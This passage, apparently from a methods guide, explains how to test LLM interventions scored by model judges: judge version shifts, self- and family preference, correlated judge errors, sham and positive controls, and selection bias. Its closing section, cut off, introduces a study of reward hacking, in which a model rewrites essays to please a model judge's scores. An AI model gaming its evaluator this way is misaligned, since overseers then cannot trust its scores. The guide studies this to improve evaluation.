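A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. In their July audit, Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and MiniMax judges from M2 to M2.7, measuring how often each matched reference labels on four datasets. Of the steps between neighbouring models, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly improved accuracy, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, whose 419 pairs are designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points between neighbouring MiniMax releases, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

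The best judge also varied with the data. GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar, MiniMax M2.7 on a set of general instructions called PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Chatbot Arena. The audit tested no interventions, so it doesn't show how often switching judges would have changed the verdict on one. Even equally accurate judges can reach different verdicts, because they can be wrong about different prompts.

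In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had the old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

Such a shift cancels if the same version scores both sets of answers. But if a team scores its baseline in spring with Qwen 3.5 and its changed answers in autumn with Qwen 3.6, the update alone could produce an apparent gain of a third of a standard deviation. Rescoring the baseline with Qwen 3.6 removes the problem.

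An update can also change how a judge ranks the answers. The evaluator then has to score every answer again, because two answers that used to have the same score may now have different ones, and no formula applied to the old scores can recover the new ranking.

Mistral-Small 3.2 did worse, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score. When it replaced version 3.1, 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% were replaced by others. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed to turn that assessment into a useful score. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on code reviews the same version could still tell good from bad. An evaluator who used its scores for proposals could easily have missed a real improvement. Zhang and Yang recommend first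 testing a new version on a set of known items, which takes about 200 calls.

### A judge from another family

In *MedUPS* (Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues, 2026), switching to a judge from a different model family moved the score by more than the lead the researchers measured. They trained Qwen3.6-27B to predict the next step in unusual medical cases. They re-scored a fixed set of answers, as a judge swap requires, although their intervention was not training-free. On 500 questions, the model's accuracy was 0.672 with a DeepSeek judge and 0.580 with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

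The two judges disagreed on 104 answers. DeepSeek accepted 75 that GPT-5.6 rejected, and GPT-5.6 accepted 29 that DeepSeek rejected. If they had been equally strict, the 104 would have split roughly 52 to 52, with a standard deviation of about 5. The count of 75 is about four and a half standard deviations above 52. This calculation is the basis of McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two judges on the same items. It leaves out the 396 answers on which they agreed, because those don't show which judge is stricter.

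The drop of 9.2 points exceeds the trained model's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol under the DeepSeek judge. The lead could still be real, because Ben Shoham and colleagues re-scored only their own strongest model. If GPT-5.6 were equally strict with both models' answers, the lead would remain. They acknowledge this and do not claim that the ranking would hold under another judge. Testing that would require the new judge to re-score both models, but GPT-5.6 would then be judging its own answers. A separate reason for caution is that a DeepSeek model also supplied the training reward.

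### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text it wrote, and family preference is the same tendency towards text from related models by the same developer. Both are easy to confuse with a real difference in quality, since the favoured model may write better.

The usual solution is to have different judges assess the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

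Counting wins would have been a misleading way to measure self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and Claude placed them only 0.97 places higher than those judges did. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the others, yet still placed them higher than the outside judges did. When the researchers revealed the models' names for 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so the judges seem to respond to something in the text. Doctors have not completed their ratings, so we don't yet know which judges' rankings were closer to expert opinion.

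The study also found a family preference of 1.27 places, but that average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. Awuni and colleagues avoided this overlap by never having a judge compare text it had written. They also show that bias can't be measured simply by how much more often a judge chooses its own family's answers than other families' answers, because the difference also depends on answer quality. It was 16.0 percentage points for Qwen and −0.4 for Yi, which suggests that only Qwen is biased, but Qwen also had the strongest answers in the panel and Yi the weakest.

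When judges score the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges favor their own family's answers by the same amount. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so the difference was 7.6 points in both cases. Across all four families, this preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. On the 248 pairs where the researchers could add human verdicts as a measure of quality, doing so hardly changed the estimate, although the two annotators had agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

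Earlier, in 2025, *Play Favorites* adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favored models from their own family. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a 2025 paper by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, used tasks with checkable answers and found that some of the apparent self-preference was justified, because the judge's own model had given the better answer.

In a test of a training-free intervention, the same model usually writes both answers, so much of the judge's preference for its own family's text cancels. The preference can return if the intervention makes the text more like the judge's own. For example, if a team puts examples written by GPT-5.6 into a Llama model's prompt, the new answers may come to resemble GPT-5.6's, and a GPT judge may reward the resemblance. This is plausible because Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned text from their own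 family about twice the probability per token that they assigned other text, and including this measure in the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%. That is only an association, since better text might also be more predictable, but it is still sensible to include a judge whose family supplied neither the answers nor the examples.

### A classifier or a rule

A trained classifier, or a rule that looks for certain words, differs more from the original judge than another chat model does. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Genesis Steering*, where they steered two models towards or away from refusing requests. Their judge, Gemma 2 27B, labelled each response as refusal, compliance, off topic or gibberish.

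On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the judge agreed with a separately trained harm classifier 94.9% of the time. The judge marked 10.0% of the responses as compliance and the classifier marked 11.5% as harmful. Most responses were refusals, however, so the two would agree often even if their verdicts were unrelated:

0.100 × 0.115 + 0.900 × 0.885 = 0.81

Correcting for chance agreement gives the reported kappa of 0.74. The rates also imply that about 8.2% of the responses were flagged by both the judge and the classifier, 1.8% by the judge alone and 3.3% by the classifier alone. The two agreed on only about six in ten of the responses that at least one of them flagged.

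The comparison for harmless requests used a rule that searches for explicit refusal phrases, such as an apology or "I must decline". The rule agreed with the judge on 85.2% of 28,400 responses, but the judge counted 46.3% as refusals and the rule 34.4%. These figures imply that the judge alone counted about 13% of the responses as refusals, and the rule alone about 1.5%. This is probably because the judge was also told to count deflecting and moralising as refusal, and a response can do either without a stock phrase. An intervention that replaced blunt refusals with polite evasion could therefore appear to reduce refusals under the rule but not under the judge.

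These figures combine every steering vector and strength the researchers tried, so they support the overall rates better than the ranking of the vectors. Checking the ranking would require measuring agreement separately for each vector.

A different kind of instrument can also be less accurate than the judge. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's toxicity task, two widely used classifiers underrated toxicity by 1.03 and 0.82 points on the seven-point scale, while the language-model judges were off by 0.16 on average. Disagreement with a poor classifier is weak evidence against a judge. Two instruments can also agree because they share a bias. A rule that looks for apologies and a judge that rewards them would both credit a model for apologising more.

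### Why agreement can mislead

Several judges that agree seem to provide more evidence than one, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose *k* judges score an answer, each with an error of variance *σ*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

(*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*ρσ*²) / *k*² = *σ*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*

The first term on the left comes from the judges' individual errors and the second from the errors that pairs of judges share. With *m* independent judges, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

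n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The effective number of independent judges, n_eff, equals the actual number, *k*, when their errors are uncorrelated and 1 when their errors are identical. As *k* grows, n_eff approaches 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.4, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote of the nine was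 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation among ten judges (five small open models, each with two prompt formats). It also tested larger models. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three prompts, to check product descriptions. The table gives the results.

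| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues, large and small models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, seven families | 21 | 0.36 | about 2.6 |

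The effective number of judges measures their independence, not their accuracy. GPT, Claude and Grok together count as only 1.41 judges, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Each of the three was accurate, but they tended to make errors on the same items.

Choosing judges from different companies does not guarantee different errors. Among the large models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Among the small models, judges from the same family shared more errors on one dataset and fewer on another. In *SynthAVE*, three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, while one family with three prompts reached 89.9%. Using another family therefore seems more useful than using another prompt for the same model, but the benefit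 may be small.

Asking the same judge repeatedly is the least useful way to check a verdict. In the July audit, errors in repeated Qwen3 verdicts on LLMBar were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Using five votes from Qwen3-1.7B instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Shared errors also distort significance tests. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether ten judges preferred one side. The preference was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they first averaged the votes on each pair. This was their most extreme case, and on mathematics questions the choice of test rarely mattered.

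The formula does not cover a systematic error that all the judges share. If every judge adds five points to the win rate because the changed answers are longer, the average of a hundred judges will also be five points too high. Agreement among the judges cannot reveal this bias. Measuring its direction, or the correlation between the judges' errors, requires trusted answers, usually labels from people.

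### What a passed or failed swap shows

The invented team sends its 500 frozen pairs to two more judges, both from model families that weren't used to generate the answers. These judges prefer the changed answers on 57% and 58% of the prompts, compared with 60% for the first judge. Each 95% interval still excludes 50%.

The difference between 60% and 57% is 15 wins. Suppose the first two judges disagree on 105 prompts, with the first choosing the changed answer on 60 of them and the second on 45. An even split would be 52.5 each, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the difference could easily be chance. The result therefore holds up under the second judge, and a preference peculiar to the first judge probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

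The team should not count this as three independent confirmations. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the three are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 1.7, independent judges. They also scored the same 500 prompts, so the team should average the three verdicts on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. It will be between 1.3 points (if the verdicts on a prompt are unrelated) and 2.2 points (if the judges always agree).

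If the second judge had returned 50%, the team would have needed to find out why. That judge might reverse its verdict whenever the order of the answers is swapped, or it might be unable to tell which answer is more candid. Either fault would make its result weak evidence against the gain. But if it reliably picked the more candid answer in pairs where people agree on the choice, and still found no gain, the team could claim only that the first judge picks the new answers more often than the old ones. Having people label the disputed pairs would help show which judge was closer to human opinion.

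Even if the two new judges reach the same verdict, the extra 80 words could still explain it, because all three judges may prefer longer answers. The team can test this by also giving the padded baseline answers to the new judges.

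## Does the intervention beat a sham one and the simplest alternative?

The invented team has so far compared its candour prompt only with the unchanged assistant, so it can't tell what in the prompt produced the gain. It therefore tests a sham intervention, a change of the same kind and size that lacks the ingredient supposed to cause the improvement. The sham is a system prompt of the same length that asks only for thorough answers and doesn't mention disagreement or doubt. The first judge prefers the sham prompt's answers to the baseline on 58% of the 500 prompts, compared with 60% for the candour prompt.

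Most of the judged gain therefore appears without any request for candour. Comparing the intervention with the untouched model measures the combined effect of every change, including the extra text, the general request to do better and any new sampling settings. Comparing it with a sham removes the effects the two share. An intervention can beat its sham and still do worse than a one-line prompt, so developers also need to know whether something simpler would work as well.

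### A sham for each kind of intervention

| Intervention | Sham | What the sham holds equal |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Generic prompt of equal length | Extra text and, if it gives instructions, the request to do well |
| Worked examples | Randomly chosen examples, or questions with the wrong answers attached | Amount and layout of the added text |
| Steering vector | Random vector of equal length at the same layer | Size of the disturbance |
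| Best-of-n sampling | Random pick from the same *n* answers | Sampling settings |
| Self-revision | Another draft after empty or mismatched feedback | Number of attempts |

A sham system prompt can be unrelated to the real one or closely matched to it. *The Quine Test* (2026) used models' 500-word descriptions of themselves as system prompts, and its placebo was 529 words about ocean currents. That placebo controls for extra words but not for the effect of an instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a closer match. Its real prompt was a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that the data don't support, while the sham reminder asked only for a clear, properly formatted choice that considered both groups. The sham produced smaller or less consistent changes in the model's internal activity, so added length and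 generic instructions could not fully explain the real reminder's effect.

A single sham text might happen to work unusually well or badly. To reduce that risk, *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) used six versions of its generic prompt, all longer than the average prompt under test.

Self-revision needs a sham because a model that gets another attempt will sometimes succeed without useful feedback. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which tested small models repairing their own code, kept the layout of the feedback but either removed the information about the error or substituted feedback from another task. It also allowed the same number of attempts with and without feedback.

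A sham can also help explain why an intervention made a model worse. In one condition of *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model that read several sampled solutions before giving its own answer did worse than when it solved the problem afresh. Reading solutions to unrelated problems, of similar total length, reproduced much of the loss, and the remaining difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bad solutions to the problem itself may therefore not have been the main cause. Of the 192 wrong answers in the sham condition, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

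The intervention and the alternatives it is compared with need the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next token. If the intervention is itself a decoding method, its rivals also need the same amount of tuning, because more tuning gives a method more chances of a lucky high score. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined min-p sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and which its inventors had reported to improve both quality and diversity. In the original comparison, which used a model as judge, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p, its main rival, and about ten times as much as basic sampling.

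Schaeffer and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of settings for each sampler and compared the best scores on a set of school mathematics problems. Min-p matched or scored below the others. After min-p's inventors pointed out a problem with the prompt format, min-p led on 2 of 12 models in a second run. The test covered only mathematics, so it provides little evidence about creative writing, but it shows how unequal tuning can create an apparent advantage.

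### Random vectors and the empathy study

Jisun's empathy-steering study used several kinds of sham. Jisun tried to make Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B express more affective empathy (responding with feeling) and cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of the person's experience). For each type of empathy, Jisun built a steering vector from 100 strong and 100 weak examples in labelled online support conversations. The steered models answered 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional. Two judges, GPT-4o and a model from Moonshot AI, scored the answers from 1 to 7, and a trained classifier scored them from 0 to 2.

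Adding the affective vector raised the classifier's affective score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. To judge whether these gains were large, Jisun compared them with the gap between each unsteered model's scores on emotional and neutral prompts. Qwen's gap was 1.10, so its gain was about 26% of the gap. The gain was 8% of the gap in Llama and 4% in Gemma, and Llama's gain appeared at only one of the two layers Jisun tried.

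Adding any vector at a layer can change a model's text and might raise a score by accident. To check for this, Jisun added 12 random vectors of the same length as the real one at the same layer. Their average effect on Qwen's affective score was 0.016, and the real vector's effect was about five standard deviations above that. A significance test based on rank alone would need at least 19 random vectors to reach p = 0.05. With 12, a real vector that was no different from the random ones would still rank first one time in 13, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.077.

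The vectors' lengths have to match exactly, because longer vectors disturb the text more. In another comparison, Jisun had scaled each vector by how much the activations normally vary along it, which left the random vectors shorter than the empathy vectors. The random vectors barely changed the text, while the cognitive vector changed much of it. When Jisun made the lengths equal, the random vectors changed the text about as much as the cognitive vector did. The amount of change was therefore no evidence that the cognitive vector represented anything related to empathy.

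The cognitive vector also served as a sham for the affective one, since it came from the same kind of data but had the wrong content. It did not raise the affective score in any of the three models. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that the gain in Qwen depended on the vector's direction.

These results don't establish that readers would find Qwen's steered answers more empathetic. The classifier was trained on the same labelled conversations as the steering vector, so both may reflect emotional wording rather than empathy. The judges' scores also differed. GPT-4o's affective scores for Qwen rose with steering strength, but the Moonshot judge's did not.

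Jisun also tried the reverse intervention, ablation, which removes a direction from the activations at every layer. If a model uses that direction to express empathy, removing it should lower the model's empathy score. Removing the cognitive direction from Gemma lowered GPT-4o's cognitive score by 0.40 points compared with removing random directions. It also shortened the answers from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o's score rose by about 0.0067 points per extra word, so the missing 34 words account for roughly 0.23 points of the drop. Adjusting for both length and differences between prompts shrank the drop to 0.13 points, with a 95% interval that included zero.

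The classifier's cognitive score fell by 0.20 before the adjustment and 0.19 after it. Length alone is an unlikely explanation for this drop because the classifier reads only the first 64 tokens and so has little opportunity to reward length, although a different form of the adjustment gave a less certain result (p = 0.06). GPT-4o's 0.40 would have looked like strong confirmation if Jisun hadn't adjusted for length, but with that adjustment and no classifier, Jisun might have dismissed the whole effect as due to length.

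### When the instrument could not have seen an effect

Adding the cognitive vector produced no measurable change in cognitive empathy in any model. The vector may still have an effect that the instrument could not detect. Concluding that it doesn't work would then be the opposite of the usual mistake, which is to credit an intervention with an effect it lacks.

A positive control guards against this error. It is a known, real difference that an instrument must detect before we trust its finding of no effect. Soumik's shortened answers were the positive control in the padding test. They showed that judges unaffected by padding could still recognise a more complete answer.

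As a positive control, Jisun checked whether each instrument scored answers to emotional prompts higher on empathy than answers to neutral ones. Both judges and the classifier easily separated the two groups on affective empathy. On cognitive empathy, GPT-4o separated them in all three models, but the Moonshot judge did so only in Gemma. The classifier separated them moderately well in Llama and Gemma but not at all in Qwen, where the average scores were the same. So if the classifier had found no effect on cognitive empathy in Qwen, that result would have been uninformative.

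Even a control that the classifier passes may be too easy. A reply to a grieving person differs from a reply to a factual question much more than steering is likely to change a reply. Jisun therefore wrote 16 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and closing. In the middle, one reply named what the person was going through and the other offered a generic acknowledgment. The classifier scored the more understanding reply higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not significantly better than chance. Its test results suggest a reason. It assigned none of 617 labelled items to the middle of its three levels of cognitive empathy, so it could detect large differences but not small ones. Jisun therefore called the effect of cognitive steering "unmeasurable" rather than zero.

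A difference between the real intervention and a good sham shows that the instrument can detect something, though not necessarily the intended property. If the instrument detects no difference, its sensitivity has to be shown some other way. The ablation result in Gemma is still interpretable because the classifier could detect the gap of 0.21 between emotional and neutral prompts, which was about as large as the classifier's drop of 0.20.

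Human judges need positive controls too. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies without knowing which was which. On eight calibration pairs written to differ in warmth, they chose the warmer reply 23 times out of 42, leaving out the times they saw no difference. On eight pairs written to differ in understanding, they chose the intended reply 21 times out of 47. Both results are close to chance. When they compared Qwen's answers, they preferred the steered version 13 times and the unsteered version 16 times, and answered "same" 19 times. Because the panel failed on the calibration pairs, this result is not evidence either way. If the panel had passed, the result would have been some evidence against a visible effect, though from only eight pairs.

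The calibration pairs may be at fault as much as the volunteers. The person who wrote the pairs decided which reply was warmer, and readers may reasonably have disagreed. A positive control works only if the difference is real, so it is safer to choose pairs that a separate group of people has already agreed on.

### Three examples against a tuned model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* made a much larger claim than the empathy study. It reported that URIAL, a method that puts three styled examples and a system prompt before each question, could match or beat instruction training. The benchmark, which the researchers assembled from existing datasets, used GPT-4 to score answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity and other qualities, and ChatGPT to score answers to 200 more for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 with URIAL and 4.44 in its officially tuned version. Llama-2-70b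 averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after tuning.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* re-tested URIAL on MT-Bench in 2024 with more models. On the first question of each conversation, the two models from the original test still scored slightly higher with URIAL than after tuning, but newer models did not. Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 out of 10 with URIAL and 8.96 after tuning. GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without instruction training, scored 7.96 with URIAL on the first question but only 5.04 on the follow-up, where the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 9.03.

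The re-test also measured how much URIAL's examples and rules contributed to its score. URIAL's code always chose the most probable next token and penalised repetition, whereas MT-Bench's default settings allow more randomness for some topics and don't penalise repetition. With URIAL's settings and no examples, the untrained Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions. Adding the URIAL prompt raised this to 7.00, so the examples and rules contributed about 0.4 points. The untrained model's score depended heavily on the decoding settings, so an evaluator who changed the settings and the prompt together could easily have credited the prompt with both effects.

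The next test was whether URIAL's three particular examples mattered. Three random examples from SkillMix, a curated set of 4,000 questions and answers, did about as well as URIAL's on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and better on average on Llama-3.1-8B. Random examples from a lower-quality set did worse than URIAL's. The benefit seems to come from good examples in general rather than from those three. The URIAL paper had already reported a hint of this, in that a different hand-picked set scored 4.64 instead of 4.63, but presented it as a sign that the method was robust.

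The poor follow-up scores were partly due to a fixable flaw in the prompt. When the researchers extended URIAL's three examples to two-turn conversations, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Mistral-7B-v0.2's rose only from 5.55 to 5.68, the same as its score with no prompt.

Later work has not settled how well the method compares with tuning. *RIDE* (2025) also chose examples for their style and reported that Mistral-7B-v0.1 beat its tuned version on three datasets. But the same model did well in both earlier studies, and its tuned version may be weak. The next version, 0.2, scored 6.99 with URIAL on first questions and 8.06 after tuning. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) tested another example-based method partly on URIAL's own benchmark, again with GPT-4 as a judge. Such a test can compare the methods but can't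 show whether the benchmark and its judges favour the style that the examples teach.

### When the sham does harm

The 2024 re-test also tried examples with parts missing or mismatched. The table gives first-question scores on MT-Bench with URIAL's three examples.

| Content of the examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions and correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
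| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions in different categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Answers without questions worked almost as well as complete examples, which suggests that the models mainly picked up how a good answer looks. But several of the sham prompts scored far below the model with no examples. On Mistral, URIAL's examples scored 2.9 points higher than answers from different categories, but 0.5 points higher than no examples. Most of the 2.9-point gap is therefore due to confusing examples lowering the model's score.

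A sham result is easiest to interpret next to the untouched model's result. Beating a sham that scores well below this baseline proves little. If the sham scores well above the baseline, something in the sham works, and the evaluator should find out what.

Even a sensible generic prompt can do harm. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested additions to a prompt on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with three sets of 30 tasks. Fixed rules checked the answers, so a judge's preferences couldn't affect the results. Appending generic rules to the user's prompt raised the number of tasks on which Qwen extracted data in the required format from 4 to 22. But it cut Qwen's passes from 26 to 9 on questions that required answers with citations from a supplied text. Llama's passes on the citation questions rose from 19 to 22, a difference small enough to be chance.

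The tests were small, and Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks alone. The citation checks tested for citation markers and expected words, so they could not show whether the answers were faithful to the text. Still, Qwen's fall of 17 passes is too large to attribute to the choice of cases. If a team had used those generic rules as its sham on the citation questions, almost any other prompt would have appeared to help.

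### The simplest alternative

Steering can beat a random vector and still be a poor choice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simply asking the model for what you want. It tested Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each answer had to include one concept while still following an unrelated instruction. Another language model wrote the prompts that asked for the concepts.

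A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

This average gives extra weight to the lowest score. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894. Steering vectors made by subtracting average activations, the type Buchan and Jisun used, averaged 0.239. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into many separate features, averaged 0.165.

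Steering had a tuning advantage in this comparison. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one the judge scored highest on half of the instructions, and reported the result on the other half. Prompting had no strength to adjust and got a single attempt. The low steering scores don't mean that the vectors had no effect, because stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, which lowers the harmonic mean sharply.

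Sparse autoencoders can do much better than this. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features using posts that people had tagged by topic. On the same benchmark, the selected features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, which had averaged 0.615 in the original study. They still did not match prompting, whose scores also rose with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to several answers that were on or near the intended topic, so some of the scores may be too low.

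They also suggest that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because these models were trained to follow instructions. This objection matters more to a researcher who wants to know what a feature does inside a model than to a developer who only needs the method that works best. A developer who reports that steering made an assistant more candid should therefore also report the result of simply asking it to be candid.

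### Reading the invented team's 58%

The invented team's intervention is already a simple prompt, so its hardest comparison is with the sham. The candour prompt's win rate is 60% and the sham's is 58%, a difference of 2 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 8 points. Both win rates use the same prompts and baseline answers, which probably narrows the interval, but not enough to exclude zero.

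The team could also have the judge compare the candour answers directly with the sham answers. Schaeffer and colleagues criticise the original min-p comparison for matching every sampler against one fixed setting. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, so an indirect comparison can mislead. A direct one takes only 500 more verdicts. It will reliably detect a win rate of about 56% or more. If the true win rate is only 52%, the team would need about 4,900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting it:

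*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 4,900

Collecting that many is probably not worthwhile, because the judge has been choosing the better answer overall, whereas the team wanted candour. A request for thoroughness may itself lead the model to state its doubts, so the two prompts could produce similar amounts of candour. The candour prompt could also produce much more candour but get little credit for it from the judge.

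The team can find out by having the judge compare the same two sets of answers only on how plainly they state disagreement or uncertainty. Before that, the judge needs a positive control. The team could collect 40 pairs of answers of equal length and similar tone, in which only one answer admits a doubt or contradicts the user, and keep the pairs where several people agree on which is more candid. A judge that picks the more candid answer in nearly all of them is sensitive enough to use. If it then finds no difference between the candour prompt and the sham, the team has good reason to think that the request for candour added little. If the judge fails the control, the team needs a better measure before it can conclude anything about candour.

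## Was the intervention tuned or selected by the judge that scores it?

Suppose the invented team wrote three drafts of its candour prompt, tried each one on the 500 prompts, and kept the draft that the first judge preferred most often. If all three drafts were only as good as the sham, with a true win rate of 58%, the highest-scoring one would still average about 60%. The candour prompt's two-point lead over the sham could then come entirely from selection bias, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

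The bias grows with the number of drafts. Take 20 useless prompts, each with a true win rate of 50%, and score each on 500 items. The standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. Let *z* be the number of standard errors by which a result exceeds 50%. The chance that one result falls below *z* is Φ(*z*), the area under the bell curve to the left of *z*, so the chance that all 20 do is Φ(*z*)²⁰. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest result, whose mean is

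∫ *z* × 20 *φ*(*z*) Φ(*z*)¹⁹ d*z* ≈ 1.87

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. The best of the 20 useless prompts therefore scores 50 + 1.87 × 2.24, or about 54%, on average. There is also a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) that at least one of them beats 50% by a statistically significant margin. The table shows the average score of the best useless prompt for other numbers of prompts and items.

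| Useless prompts tried | 50 items each | 500 items each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 52% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

These figures assume independent results. In practice, the judge compares every prompt's answers with the same baseline answers, and a weak baseline answer loses to most prompts' answers, so the results tend to be positively correlated. If their correlation is 0.5, luck adds 4.2 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 3 points, to the best of the 20 results.

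The team can remove the bias by picking its winner on the first 500 prompts and then testing only that winner on 500 new ones. The luck that helped it win does not carry over, so a useless draft again scores 50% on average. Sending the original answers to a second judge would not remove the bias, because if the winning draft happened to produce unusually good answers to those 500 prompts, the second judge would be scoring the same answers.

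*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the loss can be. The study used GEPA, an automatic optimiser in which a language model reads an agent's failures and rewrites its prompts. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 and wrote research reports with citations. Its score, from 0 to 1, depended largely on whether model judges rated the citations as supporting the claims.

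GEPA produced six new versions, and the best of them raised the average score on 24 validation tasks from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 tasks about other topics, it raised the average from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval that still excluded zero (0.051 to 0.107).

Lumer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage in the gain to choosing the winning prompt on few tasks with a noisy judge. They don't blame the memorised training answers that made up nearly half of the prompt, because those answers earned no extra reward even on the questions they came from. The remaining gain persisted under a judge from another model family, and a hand-written version of the optimiser's advice reproduced most of that gain.

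### Essays revised to please a judge

Testing on fresh prompts removes the effect of luck but not of the judge's systematic preferences, because an intervention adapted to those preferences will score well on new prompts too. Self-revision is especially prone to this problem when the model revises each answer in response to the judge's comments.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) ran its experiment on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and wrote suggestions. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers repeated this under four settings, varying whether the judge and the author could each see one earlier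 round or three.

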